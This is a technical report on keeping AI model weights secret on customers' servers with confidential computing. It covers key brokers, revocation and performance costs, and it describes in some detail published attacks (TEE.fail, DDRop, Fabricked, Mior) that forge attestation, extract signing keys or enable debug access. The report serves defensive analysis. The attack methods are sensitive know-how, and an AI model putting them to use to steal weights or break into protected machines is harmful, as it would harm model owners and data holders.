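The tests show that the broker makes the right decision when it receives correct evidence. They would also pass on a laptop without a TEE, so a developer still has to test the actual machine. The hardware trials in the cloud are better evidence, but they don't show how well the system would protect the weights in a building whose owner wants them, because a cloud company has little interest in stealing a tester's model.

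### Withdrawing access

WCM requires the protected program to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop answering and erase its key if it fails to renew. The developer can therefore withdraw access by telling the broker to refuse the next renewal, for instance if the hospital stops paying or somebody finds a flaw in the serving software.

With hourly renewal, a hospital that loses its permission just after renewing can use the model for almost another hour. Renewing every minute would shorten that period but also stop the model whenever the connection to the broker failed for more than a minute. The program also needs a clock that the host cannot slow down, which Siddique leaves each deployment to provide. He adds that changing a status in Python code does not prove that the key has gone from memory. The program must also clear the decrypted weights from the GPU, since they remain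 usable without the key.

If this works, the hospital is left with an encrypted file, though withdrawal cannot recover weights that have already leaked from the TEE.

### Limits on time, number and place

The same gate can enforce other terms of a licence. The signature check in the OML proposal failed because the host could delete it. Inside a TEE, the same simple check works, because deleting it changes the measurement and the broker will not release the key to the changed program.

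The broker can already enforce a time limit by stopping renewal on the agreed date. To limit the number of uses, it can grant runs in small batches tied to each start of the program, which prevents rollback. The program can also limit the size of each use. *Bilateral Protection* caps the length of every prompt and answer, and accepts only two kinds of request. Only the model's owner can supply the key, and only the client can ask for an answer.

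Location is harder to control, because an attestation report does not include the machine's location. Each GPU has its own signing key, so the developer could record the hospital's GPUs when they are installed and have the broker refuse all others. This ties the model to particular chips, but if the hospital moved the server abroad, its reports would look the same. A developer who has promised a government that a model will stay in the country therefore needs inspections or some other evidence of where the server is.

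### Models on customers' premises

Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar gate for Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their servers. Each application runs in a small confidential virtual machine, and a program inside it requests the model key from a broker outside. Nvidia lists what the design does not cover, including flaws in the application and traffic between applications. The operator can also switch the model off at any time.

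Google lets customers run its Gemini models in their own buildings through Google Distributed Cloud. Google and Nvidia announced this offering, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, in April 2025. Nvidia said the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data would stay private, and the model's owner could guard against unauthorised access and tampering. Protecting the model is the harder of the two on a customer's premises, because the customer controls both the building and the server.

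Some Google Distributed Cloud customers have no internet connection. Their sites could not reach an outside broker, so a protocol such as WCM would need a broker on the premises, in hardware the customer cannot open. The developer would also have to either give up the ability to withdraw access quickly or send someone to the site with each renewal.

The customer also faces a security risk, because it is running a sealed program on its network that it cannot inspect, and the program will read patient records. In *Bilateral Protection*, the customer withholds its data until it is satisfied with the program, just as the owner withholds the key. A hospital can also block all the program's network traffic except its connection to the broker.

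### What each generation encrypts

A confidential GPU protects data in different ways depending on where the data is. The differences matter most to an attacker with physical access.

| Data | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| In the processor's memory | Encrypted by TDX or SEV-SNP | Encrypted by TDX or SEV-SNP |
| Between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| In the GPU's memory | Not encrypted, but closed to the host's software | Sources disagree |
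| Between GPUs (NVLink) | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the B100 would introduce memory encryption, but they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured speed and did not examine security. Yin and Wang say that Nvidia protects the memory with access controls, not encryption. They cite an analysis of the architecture, and their own measurements are consistent with it, since a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications over 6.4 GB of weights took only 0.12 percent longer in confidential mode. Fast encryption hardware could produce the same result. Until Nvidia clearly documents whether the memory is encrypted, a developer should assume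 that anyone who can tap it can read the weights. Tapping it is difficult because the memory chips are in the same package as the processor.

When a model is too large for one GPU, the links between GPUs also need protection. Each GPU keeps its share of the weights, so mostly intermediate results cross the links, but these can also reveal the weights. Nvidia's design for Hopper GPUs assigned a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and treated the wiring between them as private. This keeps out a cloud company's other customers, but doesn't protect against a server's owner who taps the wiring.

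On the B300, Nvidia encrypts these links, and a confidential virtual machine can use one, two, four or eight GPUs. However, Yin and Wang found that the host runs the software that manages the switches between GPUs, and that the attestation report covers neither that software nor the routes it sets up. The developer can therefore check that the GPUs are in confidential mode, but can't verify the routing.

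### What the protection costs

Published figures for the slowdown on confidential GPUs range from under 1 percent to almost 40 percent. Much of the difference comes from the software that serves the model, such as vLLM or SGLang.

| Source | Hardware | Model and settings | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor with TDX | Llama 2; 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | Under 10% |
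| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B; vLLM, various lengths and loads | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B; standard SGLang, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B; modified SGLang, 32 requests at once | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7; modified SGLang, long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same | 2.8–3.6% |
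| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several models; vLLM | 13–27% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B in 8-bit format; modified SGLang, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

None of these sources is fully independent. Chrapek and colleagues are academics who received some support from Intel. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, both confidential computing companies. Nvidia sells the GPUs and advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but its own table includes a setting at 92.5 percent. Yin and Wang reported the least favorable figures, mostly from single runs.

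They all agree that the GPU calculates about as fast as before. The delay arises when the processor and the GPU communicate. The processor directs the GPU through a stream of small commands, and Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra time for each one:

$$\text{extra time per step} \approx \text{number of commands} \times 12\ \mu\text{s}.$$

In a test of Qwen3.5-9B running on vLLM with eight simultaneous requests, each step produced one token per request and needed about 185 commands. The formula gives 2.2 milliseconds of extra time per step. The measured step time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, which cut throughput by a third. The relative slowdown is smaller with larger batches, because each step takes longer while the number of commands stays about the same.

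A serving program can also bundle a whole step into one command, which reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent in a simplified test. The other main remedy is to move copying to a separate worker. Serving programs normally fetch each new token from the GPU while the next step is running, but in confidential mode that copy makes other work wait. A separate worker restores the overlap. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the lost performance by changing one vLLM setting, and up to 92 percent with a separate worker under heavy load, though they could not repeat the second result before their access to the machine ended.

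Asad and Grunseid's most favourable result needs some caution because they measured the 34 to 39 percent loss on a model with 8 billion parameters and the 1.2 percent loss on one with 72 billion, whose longer steps would have reduced the relative overhead even without the modifications. However, they also report that the modifications cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

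With several GPUs, encrypting the links causes a performance loss that better software cannot remove. The loss is greatest for long prompts with short answers. With eight B200s and 1,024 input tokens, it was 14 percent for 256-token answers and close to 1 percent for 2,048-token answers. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent slower because the GPUs exchange so much data.

A hospital can therefore expect to lose a few percent if it serves long answers with up-to-date software, but it may lose a third if it installs a standard version and changes nothing. For a small model with few users, it might not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that, at Google's cloud prices, a confidential GPU handling few requests at once could cost up to twice as much per token as an Intel processor with TDX. The Intel processor also encrypts its memory, which the H100 does not.

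### An approved program can still leak

Attestation lets the developer check which program is running, but someone must first decide that the program is safe. Siddique gives the example of a serving program with a function for exporting the weights. If the developer approves that program, the broker will give it the key, and the function will still be able to export the weights.

A mistake in the program is more likely than an obvious export function, which few developers would approve. The hospital is well placed to exploit a mistake because it supplies the prompts, files and network traffic, and it has plenty of code to search for one. Chrapek and colleagues note that TDX requires trusting a complete operating system and its services, whereas SGX, Intel's older TEE, can run an application with only a minimal layer of system software. SGX was harder to work with, and slowed down by up to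 230 percent when running across two processors.

*Bilateral Protection* shows how much a careful developer has to remove or restrict. Its virtual machine has no interactive console or cloud-management agent, and it does not write memory to disk, either to free up memory or after a crash. The program that handles requests runs without special privileges, and the system restricts loading new kernel modules and tracing other programs. The experimental versions contained extra switches, so the researchers gave them separate measurements that an owner would not approve for normal use.

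Every update also changes the measurement. When a developer fixes a flaw in the serving program, it has to approve the new version and remove the old one from the list. If the old version stays on the list, the host could go back to it, as on the phones with MediaTek chips. With a broker, the developer can enforce the removal itself. The old version cannot obtain the key again, and any copy already running has to stop at its next renewal.

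Some leaks are possible even without a programming mistake. Neither *Bilateral Protection* nor the design by Chantasantitam and colleagues addresses side channels, such as timing. Attestation also doesn't stop the hospital from training an imitation on the model's answers.

### The signatures behind the reports

The whole chain depends on digital signatures. Intel signs TDX quotes with ECDSA on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and AMD and Nvidia sign their reports with ECDSA on 384-bit curves. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA signing key from the matching public key. Its owner could then forge a report from a nonexistent machine, and the broker would release the weights to the forger.

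To prepare for this, OPAQUE is adding post-quantum cryptography from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates so that its signed evidence will remain verifiable, according to Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*. This covers only OPAQUE's own signatures, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia would have to change the ones their chips make. Existing GPUs may not be able to switch if the manufacturer has fused the signing key into the chip, as Nvidia does.

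The encryption of the model key may need replacing sooner than the signatures. A forged signature is useful only while a broker still accepts it, but the hospital can save the encrypted model key and weights today and decrypt them once a computer can break the transport key. If the transport key is a conventional type, this attack is harmless only if the weights have lost their value by then.

An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge attestations without a quantum computer. Pogorelec points out that a verifier cannot tell from a valid signature whether the key is still in the hardware or an attacker has it. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail have extracted attestation keys from processors that were working as designed.

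## TEE.fail and DDRop: physical attacks on server memory

A server's memory is on modules that a technician can remove in minutes. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and can read or alter all the data that passes through. The processor encrypts whatever it sends to a TEE's memory, so the interposer reads only ciphertext. In 2025 and 2026, however, researchers used interposers to defeat Intel's and AMD's server TEEs in four attacks. The attacks exploited two weaknesses of memory encryption that its designers had accepted so that it could cover large memories.

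### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a way of using AES on blocks of 16 bytes. For a block $P$ at the physical address $a$, the ciphertext is

$$C = E_K(P \oplus T_a) \oplus T_a,$$

where $K$ is the key and $T_a$ is a number that the processor calculates from the address with a second key. Because of $T_a$, the same data looks different at two addresses. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so a program that writes the same block to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext twice. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, finds this property in all the current server TEEs that the interposers attacked.

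An observer can use deterministic encryption to build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their meanings. Suppose a program records a patient's test result as "positive" or "negative", always at the same address. The interposer captures one of two ciphertexts, and an attacker who learns what one of them means can read every later result without the key. Intel (2026) acknowledges this weakness in a technical paper and suggests that programs mix fresh random numbers into sensitive data at every write, which takes extra storage. Adding randomness only once makes the dictionary larger but doesn't prevent an attacker from building it.

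Model weights are a poor target for this method. A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, which allows too many combinations to list, and the attacker would already need to know some weights to label the entries. A cryptographic key that a program uses a few bits at a time is a much better target.

### Old data that still decrypts

The encryption also lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written. If a program replaces the number 63 with 64 and an attacker makes the next read return the old ciphertext, the processor decrypts it to 63 without an error.

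Intel's earlier version of SGX, for PCs, prevented both problems. According to *SecScale* (2024), it kept a counter for each block of memory, increased it at every write, and used it in encrypting the block. The same data therefore produced different ciphertext each time it was written, and an old block no longer matched its counter. To stop an attacker from restoring the old counter along with the old block, SGX arranged the counters in a tree. Each node held counters for the nodes below it, and the top of the tree stayed inside the processor.

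The tree slowed memory access more as the protected memory grew. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that each additional level multiplied the protected memory by eight. According to an Intel support note, the limit rose from 256 MB to 512 GB per processor, a factor of 2,048. Covering that much memory with the tree would have taken four more levels, and the processor would have had to fetch and check counters from them while reading data. Chhabra, Alameldeen and colleagues reported that even the best designs of the time slowed memory-heavy programs by a factor of 2.3 on average.

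Johnson and colleagues removed the tree and switched to AES-XTS, which adds only a small delay to each access. They kept software attackers out by other means, including access controls inside the processor and a check at startup that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory. They acknowledge in their paper that, against physical attacks, the new design protects neither integrity nor freshness, and that it keeps data confidential only from someone who sees the ciphertext once, such as a thief who removes the modules from a machine. An attacker with an interposer can collect ciphertext for weeks, so the design does not keep data confidential from them.

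### Four interposers

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Watches traffic | Attestation key from SGX |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses | Access to SGX memory, false attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Watches traffic | Keys behind Intel's SGX and TDX attestation |
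| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Drops writes | Debug access to a TDX virtual machine, false attestation on TDX |

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, compares WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks on DDR4, the older type of memory. In WireTap, the attacker only observed memory traffic, but recovered the key SGX uses to sign its attestation reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. In Battering RAM, the attacker made two addresses lead to the same place in memory and could then read and change protected data through the second address.

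Intel TDX and the newest version of AMD SEV-SNP run on DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap than DDR4. Their users could hope to be safe from these attacks until TEE.fail extended the attacks to DDR5.

### How TEE.fail exposed an attestation key

In *Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail for a 2026 conference, Chuang, Seto and colleagues say they tapped a memory bus for under $1,000, while an earlier study had put the cost at about $170,000. They used tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated second-hand logic analyser, which records electrical signals. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6.

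The interposer monitored only one memory channel. The researchers also controlled the operating system, as a dishonest host would, so they could direct the data they wanted to that channel and force it out of the processor's cache.

The researchers targeted the key one step above the attestation key. In a TDX machine, Intel's quoting enclave signs reports with the attestation key, and a second Intel program certifies that key with a provisioning certification key (PCK). Intel issues the PCK's certificate. Both programs run in SGX, so their working data passes through the server's ordinary memory in encrypted form.

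The second program signs with ECDSA, which multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by each signature's secret number $k$. To save time, the program prepares a table of multiples, then looks up one entry for each small group of bits in $k$. With four-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit $k$ takes 64 lookups. Because equal data gives equal ciphertext, Chuang and colleagues could build a dictionary of the encrypted entries and match the traffic from each lookup against it to find which entry the program had used, and so the corresponding bits of $k$.

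The rest is school algebra. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, with

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \pmod n,$$

where $h$ is a hash of the message, $n$ is a public constant and $d$ is the secret key. Anyone who knows $k$ can rearrange this to

$$d = (s k - h)\,r^{-1} \pmod n.$$

In a toy version with $n = 23$, $h = 5$, $r = 3$, $s = 18$ and $k = 4$, the attacker calculates 18 × 4 − 5 = 67. Dividing 67 by 23 leaves a remainder of 21, and dividing 21 by 3 gives the secret key, 7. On the real machine, the researchers needed to observe only one signing operation.

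The machine had the status "UpToDate" when the attackers took the key, so even a broker with the strictest update policy would have accepted its reports.

On AMD, TEE.fail extracted a signing key that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, was using inside a confidential virtual machine. A feature AMD added to Zen 5 hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide it on the wires. TEE.fail did not extract the key that a separate security processor uses to sign SEV-SNP's reports, although *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) later obtained the secret behind that key on an older AMD generation through software alone.

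### A GPU workload with no protection

With a stolen PCK, an attacker can create an attestation key on any computer, certify it with the PCK, and use it to sign any report. Chuang and colleagues used this attack against dstack, Phala's toolkit for running applications in TDX machines with Nvidia GPUs.

A GPU's report does not show which computer is using it. That information comes from the processor's report, which Chuang and colleagues could now forge. They took a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, a programming notebook host and a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE. The researchers didn't extract a key from the GPU or break its isolation.

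The same deception would work against a key broker for model weights. The attacker would forge a processor report with the approved measurement, put their own public key in it and attach a borrowed GPU report. The reports would pass the broker's checks, and the broker would encrypt the model key for the attacker. The attacker could then decrypt the weights file on an ordinary PC, without ever having run a protected copy of the model on the tapped server.

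If a broker accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, its security depends on every such processor, including those that attackers have bought. A key stolen from one machine therefore matters beyond that machine. The thief can remove the interposer, sell the server and keep using the key, or give copies of it to others. Intel can revoke the key only after it learns of the theft.

All validators on the Secret Network blockchain, the computers that process its transactions, hold the same master key inside SGX. Chuang and colleagues tapped one node, extracted its private key and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. They did not touch the attestation system, so repairing attestation alone would not prevent the attack. A model that many customers share might be vulnerable in a similar way. If a protected machine uses a similar elliptic-curve method to receive its model key, an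 attacker might extract the transport key that protects the delivery.

### DDRop and the missing write

Battering RAM's method does not work on DDR5 because the newer memory receives commands in a different format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an interposer that makes a write command look faulty to the memory module. The module discards the command, and the interposer blocks the module's error signal. The old contents stay in memory, and the processor later reads and decrypts them as if they were current.

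The parts for one system cost $159 when ordered for ten, not counting labour or research. TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus to suit its old equipment, which made the attack easier to notice. DDRop runs at full DDR5 speed, and someone can install it in minutes during a single visit. After that, whoever runs the host controls the rest of the attack through software.

On Intel TDX, dropping writes gave the attacker control over protected memory. A virtual machine's page tables map its addresses to physical memory. If the hypervisor could edit them, it could give one machine access to another's data, so TDX encrypts the tables and leaves them to the TDX module, the same trusted component that takes measurements. When the module sets up a new table, it first fills the space with blank entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the space still contains ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier,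 which decrypts to entries of the attacker's choosing. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

They showed what an attacker could do with this in two case studies.

An attacker can switch on debugging in a victim's protected machine and read its memory. TDX normally prevents the hypervisor from inspecting a protected machine unless a developer started it with debugging on, a setting stored as one bit in the machine's control data. The victim's data is encrypted under a different key from the attacker's, so whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to random noise. Each attempt therefore has a 50 percent chance of setting the debug bit to 1, and the attacker needs two attempts on average. The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory in readable form through the ordinary debugging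 functions. Afterward, the attacker restores the original ciphertext, and the victim continues running with its attestation status unchanged.

On a GPU server, that memory could contain the model key, and the decrypted weights pass through it on their way to the GPU.

To forge a measurement, the attacker starts their own virtual machine with any software they like. The machine's control data is encrypted with its own key, so the attacker can write exact values into it and replace the launch measurement with that of an approved program. When the machine requests a report, the TDX module puts the false measurement into a valid report. The attacker can also fake the registers that record later software, because the machine's own startup code fills them in and a modified version can enter the approved hashes.

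The attacker forges the measurement by getting a genuine processor to sign a false one, rather than by stealing a signing key as in TEE.fail. Each forgery therefore requires the tapped machine. But a broker would still release the model key, which the attacker needs to obtain only once.

De Meulemeester and colleagues also made AMD SEV-SNP accept stale memory, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited. The researchers demonstrated the forged attestation and the debug attack on TDX. Stale memory could still harm a developer who relies on an AMD machine to limit a customer's use. If a program keeps its count of runs in memory and the interposer drops the write that changes 63 to 64, the program may count the next run as the 64th again. The researchers did not try this, and a real attacker would have to find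 that write among a great many others.

### What Intel's stronger mode prevents

Both case studies work in TDX's default mode, which Intel calls logical integrity. The newer processors also offer a cryptographic integrity mode. In this mode, the processor calculates a check value of about 28 bits for every 64 bytes of memory from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, and stores it with the data. When it reads the data back, it recalculates the value and returns an error if it doesn't match the stored one.

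This check stops the debug attack because the attacker's data has a check value made under the wrong key, which has about a 1 in 268 million chance of matching. The measurement forgery still works because the attacker writes to their own machine's data under the correct key. The check also doesn't catch the old page table, because an old block still matches its old check value and the calculation doesn't include when the processor wrote the block.

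These results match Intel's own summary of the two modes. According to Intel, neither mode prevents a physical attacker from replaying old data, both provide only partial confidentiality, and cryptographic integrity gives partial protection against physical tampering. Both modes use AES-XTS, so the dictionary method behind TEE.fail remains possible in principle.

Cryptographic integrity is still worth requiring because it protects a running machine against the easier of the two thefts. It makes the memory somewhat less reliable, since the check values take up space otherwise used for error correction.

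### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption does not cover such attacks and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

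Intel and AMD had disclosed these limits before the attacks. Intel's 2021 paper lists the missing protections, and an AMD presentation by Singh excludes attacks on data buses while the system is running, so it's hard to accuse either vendor of breaking a promise.

Other descriptions of the technology have encouraged buyers to expect more protection. An older AMD white paper recommends full memory encryption where physical attacks are a concern, and mentions remote data centres with limited physical security. That advice makes sense against stolen memory modules, but a buyer could easily assume it covers interposers too. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the racks. Somebody could also plant an interposer during delivery, or a government could compel access.

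The vendors' position is at least workable for a rented cloud machine. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue that a large provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tapping its own servers. The provider is then a third party with little interest in the secret, and its guards and locked racks provide the physical protection that the chip lacks.

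When a model is shipped to a customer's premises, there is no such third party. The customer can open the server and is also the party from whom the developer wants to keep the weights, so a threat model that excludes physical attacks excludes the main attacker. The hardware can still protect the weights from the customer's software and from employees who can log in but cannot reach the machine. That is valuable if the customer is honest and one of its administrators isn't, but the developer is then relying on the customer's good faith, much as with an ordinary licence.

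The price of the equipment will not deter a thief who wants a valuable model. Skill is a larger obstacle, since the DDRop team included nine researchers from three universities and Google. However, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team is releasing the board designs, firmware and attack code, so a later attacker can start from a working design. A hospital is still unlikely to steal weights, because it has little use for them and would face serious legal risk. A competitor or a foreign government agency that buys a licence through another company would be more likely to do so.

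### Repairing the memory encryption

The most complete remedy would be to bring back counters and a tree, or an equivalent, at the scale of a modern server. Encryption that changed with every write would defeat the dictionary method, and freshness checks would expose a dropped write. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes a microcode update cannot fix the encryption on current processors, so customers would have to buy new ones.

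The slowdown that led Intel to drop the tree may matter less for models on GPUs, because the weights stay in the GPU's memory after loading and much less of the traffic goes through the processor's memory. A processor could also reserve this slow protection for small, critical items such as signing keys, page tables and control data. That would block the methods TEE.fail and DDRop used against TDX, though not every use of stale data. Until Intel or AMD sells such a processor, a developer can only limit the damage.

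### Checks at startup

Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack that also made two addresses lead to the same memory. According to KU Leuven, the university where both projects were based, Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes that look for overlapping addresses while the machine starts. The Battering RAM team says its interposer got past these fixes by "behaving transparently during startup" and redirecting addresses only later (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

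The DDRop interposer can likewise stay off until an attacker who controls the host's software switches it on. Repeating the checks while the machine runs would help only if the interposer happened to be active during a check and affected the memory being tested. Startup checks catch altered memory modules and cruder devices, but passing them doesn't rule out an interposer.

### Lists of known machines

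A broker can reject reports signed with a stolen key if it has a list of the machines that should be sending them. Every current server TEE has an identifier unique to the processor. On Intel machines, this identifier is in the certificate that Intel issues for the PCK, so a thief who forges reports with a stolen PCK cannot make them appear to come from another processor. A developer could therefore register the hospital's processors with the broker, just as it could register the hospital's GPUs.

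Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, turns such a list into certificates. The organisation that manages a machine signs the machine's identifier, and the verifier checks that it matches the one in the attestation evidence. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer to revoke the key. The prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm, although the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

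Intel and AMD have narrower versions. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its Intel machines. AMD offers a signing key that identifies the cloud provider, but apparently only to cloud companies.

An inventory greatly reduces the number of possible attackers, because an attacker has to tap a machine on the list. Without one, anybody with a suitable server and $1,000 of equipment could try to obtain the model. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. If the hospital taps its registered server, the broker accepts the stolen key because it belongs to a registered processor. It accepts DDRop's forged measurement for the same reason.

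### Guarded sites and Apple's ledger

To keep the customer away from the hardware, the developer can insist that the server stay in a data centre that neither of them runs. The developer then needs evidence that the model is there. Rezabek and colleagues link the TEE's report to a second report from a TPM chip that the cloud provider vouches for, and they have built a version on Google's TDX servers. Linking the reports stops a dishonest operator from running the workload on an unguarded machine while presenting reports from a guarded one. Sakurai objects that TPMs have their own weaknesses and are slow, citing 300 to 550 milliseconds per report. That delay is negligible, though, if the broker checks the machine only when it releases or renews a key.

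Apple combines guarded data centres with a hardware inventory. In June 2026 it announced that Private Cloud Compute, its service for processing users' AI requests, would expand from its own data centres to Google Cloud. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, the Google machines use Intel TDX, Nvidia's confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet to reduce the risk of supply-chain tampering. Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple had not yet put all the protections in place when it announced the expansion, and planned to add the rest during beta testing.

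If Apple's devices refuse any machine that is not in the ledger, a key stolen from a processor elsewhere will be useless against the service. The ledger cannot show whether anyone has opened a listed server since Apple recorded it, so Apple still depends on Google to guard its buildings. This division of work is reasonable because Google has a strong commercial reason to do it well and Apple can take its business elsewhere.

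A model developer could copy the arrangement by placing the hospital's server in an independent data centre and listing its processors and GPUs with the broker. But patient records would then leave the building, which the hospital wanted a local installation to prevent. The data centre's staff could also attack the TEE holding those records with the same $159 board.

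## Fabricked and Mior: attacks by the host's own software

Intel and AMD could dismiss DDRop because they never promised to stop an attacker with physical access. Their promise covers attacks by the host's administrator, who controls the hypervisor and the firmware but doesn't open the server. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, most of them at ETH Zurich, repeatedly defeated AMD's SEV-SNP using only an administrator's access.

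### The table that guards memory

An AMD server processor contains a small separate processor, the Platform Security Processor, which runs only firmware that AMD has signed. It creates confidential virtual machines, measures them and signs their attestation reports. It also fills in the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner and access permissions of each 4-kilobyte page of memory. The hardware checks this table at every memory access and blocks the hypervisor from writing to pages that belong to a confidential virtual machine.

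The ownership table is stored in ordinary memory, so some of its entries protect the pages that hold the table. Anyone who controls those entries can rewrite all the others.

The secure processor also keeps a page of data about each virtual machine, including its measurement and a bit that permits debugging. It encrypts this page, but only the ownership table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, *FABRICKED*, 2026).

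### Why untrusted firmware sets the routes

AMD builds its server processors from several chips and connects them with a network called Infinity Fabric. The network routes some addresses to main memory and others to devices such as a GPU. The devices vary by motherboard, so AMD lets the motherboard's firmware (the UEFI or BIOS) program the routes to them at every startup. The secure processor programs the routes to main memory and locks them.

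On an ordinary server this is harmless, because everyone trusts the firmware and the hypervisor. AMD's rules for SEV-SNP treat both as potentially hostile. However, XCA, the ETH Zurich team's website on these attacks, explains that both can still change how the network behaves. The secure processor assumes that its writes to memory will arrive.

### Fabricked

Fabricked, which the team published in April 2026, breaks that assumption in four steps:

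1. The host installs altered motherboard firmware that skips two calls to the secure processor, one of which would have locked the device routes.
2. Just before SEV-SNP starts, the hypervisor adds a device route that covers the addresses of the ownership table.
3. The secure processor writes the table's initial entries. Its requests follow device routes before memory routes, so the entries go to a place where no device exists and disappear. The secure processor doesn't notice and reports success.
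4. The hypervisor removes the false route. The table in memory still contains whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand, including entries that let it change the table.

Schlüter and colleagues then used this control to carry out two attacks, both of which the DDRop team later carried out on Intel TDX. In the first, they switched on debugging in a running virtual machine by overwriting its encrypted debug bit until it changed, which took an average of 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 runs. In the second, they gave an altered virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, which worked every time.

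A model developer could lose the model key and the weights just as with DDRop, but the host doesn't need an interposer.

The attack requires a motherboard that accepts altered firmware. Many manufacturers add a chip that accepts only firmware they have signed, and cloud companies restrict what customers can install, so the team bought a board without such a chip. SEV-SNP does not take that chip into account, and a customer who wants to steal a model can choose a board without one.

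Schlüter and colleagues tested only an EPYC 9135, from AMD's Zen 5 generation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) mentions "some Zen 5-based products" in its summary but lists updates for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which go back to Zen 3. AMD says the flaw arose because the secure processor's firmware did not check that the routes were locked. Schlüter and colleagues had proposed adding this check and having the secure processor rebuild its memory map afterwards. They also wanted the secure processor's requests to follow memory routes first, but could not tell whether that would need new hardware.

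### Mior and its relatives

Mior became public in November 2026. The ETH Zurich team again redirected the secure processor's traffic during startup, but this time sent it to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team believes the secure processor reads the values back to check them. A graphics card can return the values written to it, so startup finished without errors while part of the real table stayed uninitialized. A server that runs AI models usually has a suitable card.

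The host has the same powers in Mior as in Fabricked, and the debug attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. It also worked with Zen 5's ciphertext hiding switched on. That feature helps against older attacks such as HyperTheft and CipherSteal, which, according to Schlüter and colleagues, used visible ciphertext to obtain neural networks' weights and users' inputs.

The researchers describe Mior as a separate flaw rather than a bypass of the Fabricked fix, and it also worked on firmware from before that fix. They ran it on one Zen 5 chip and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. AMD accepted responsibility for fixing Mior, which it did not do for the physical attacks. It lists new firmware for the secure processor dated 12 August 2026, and planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware in December.

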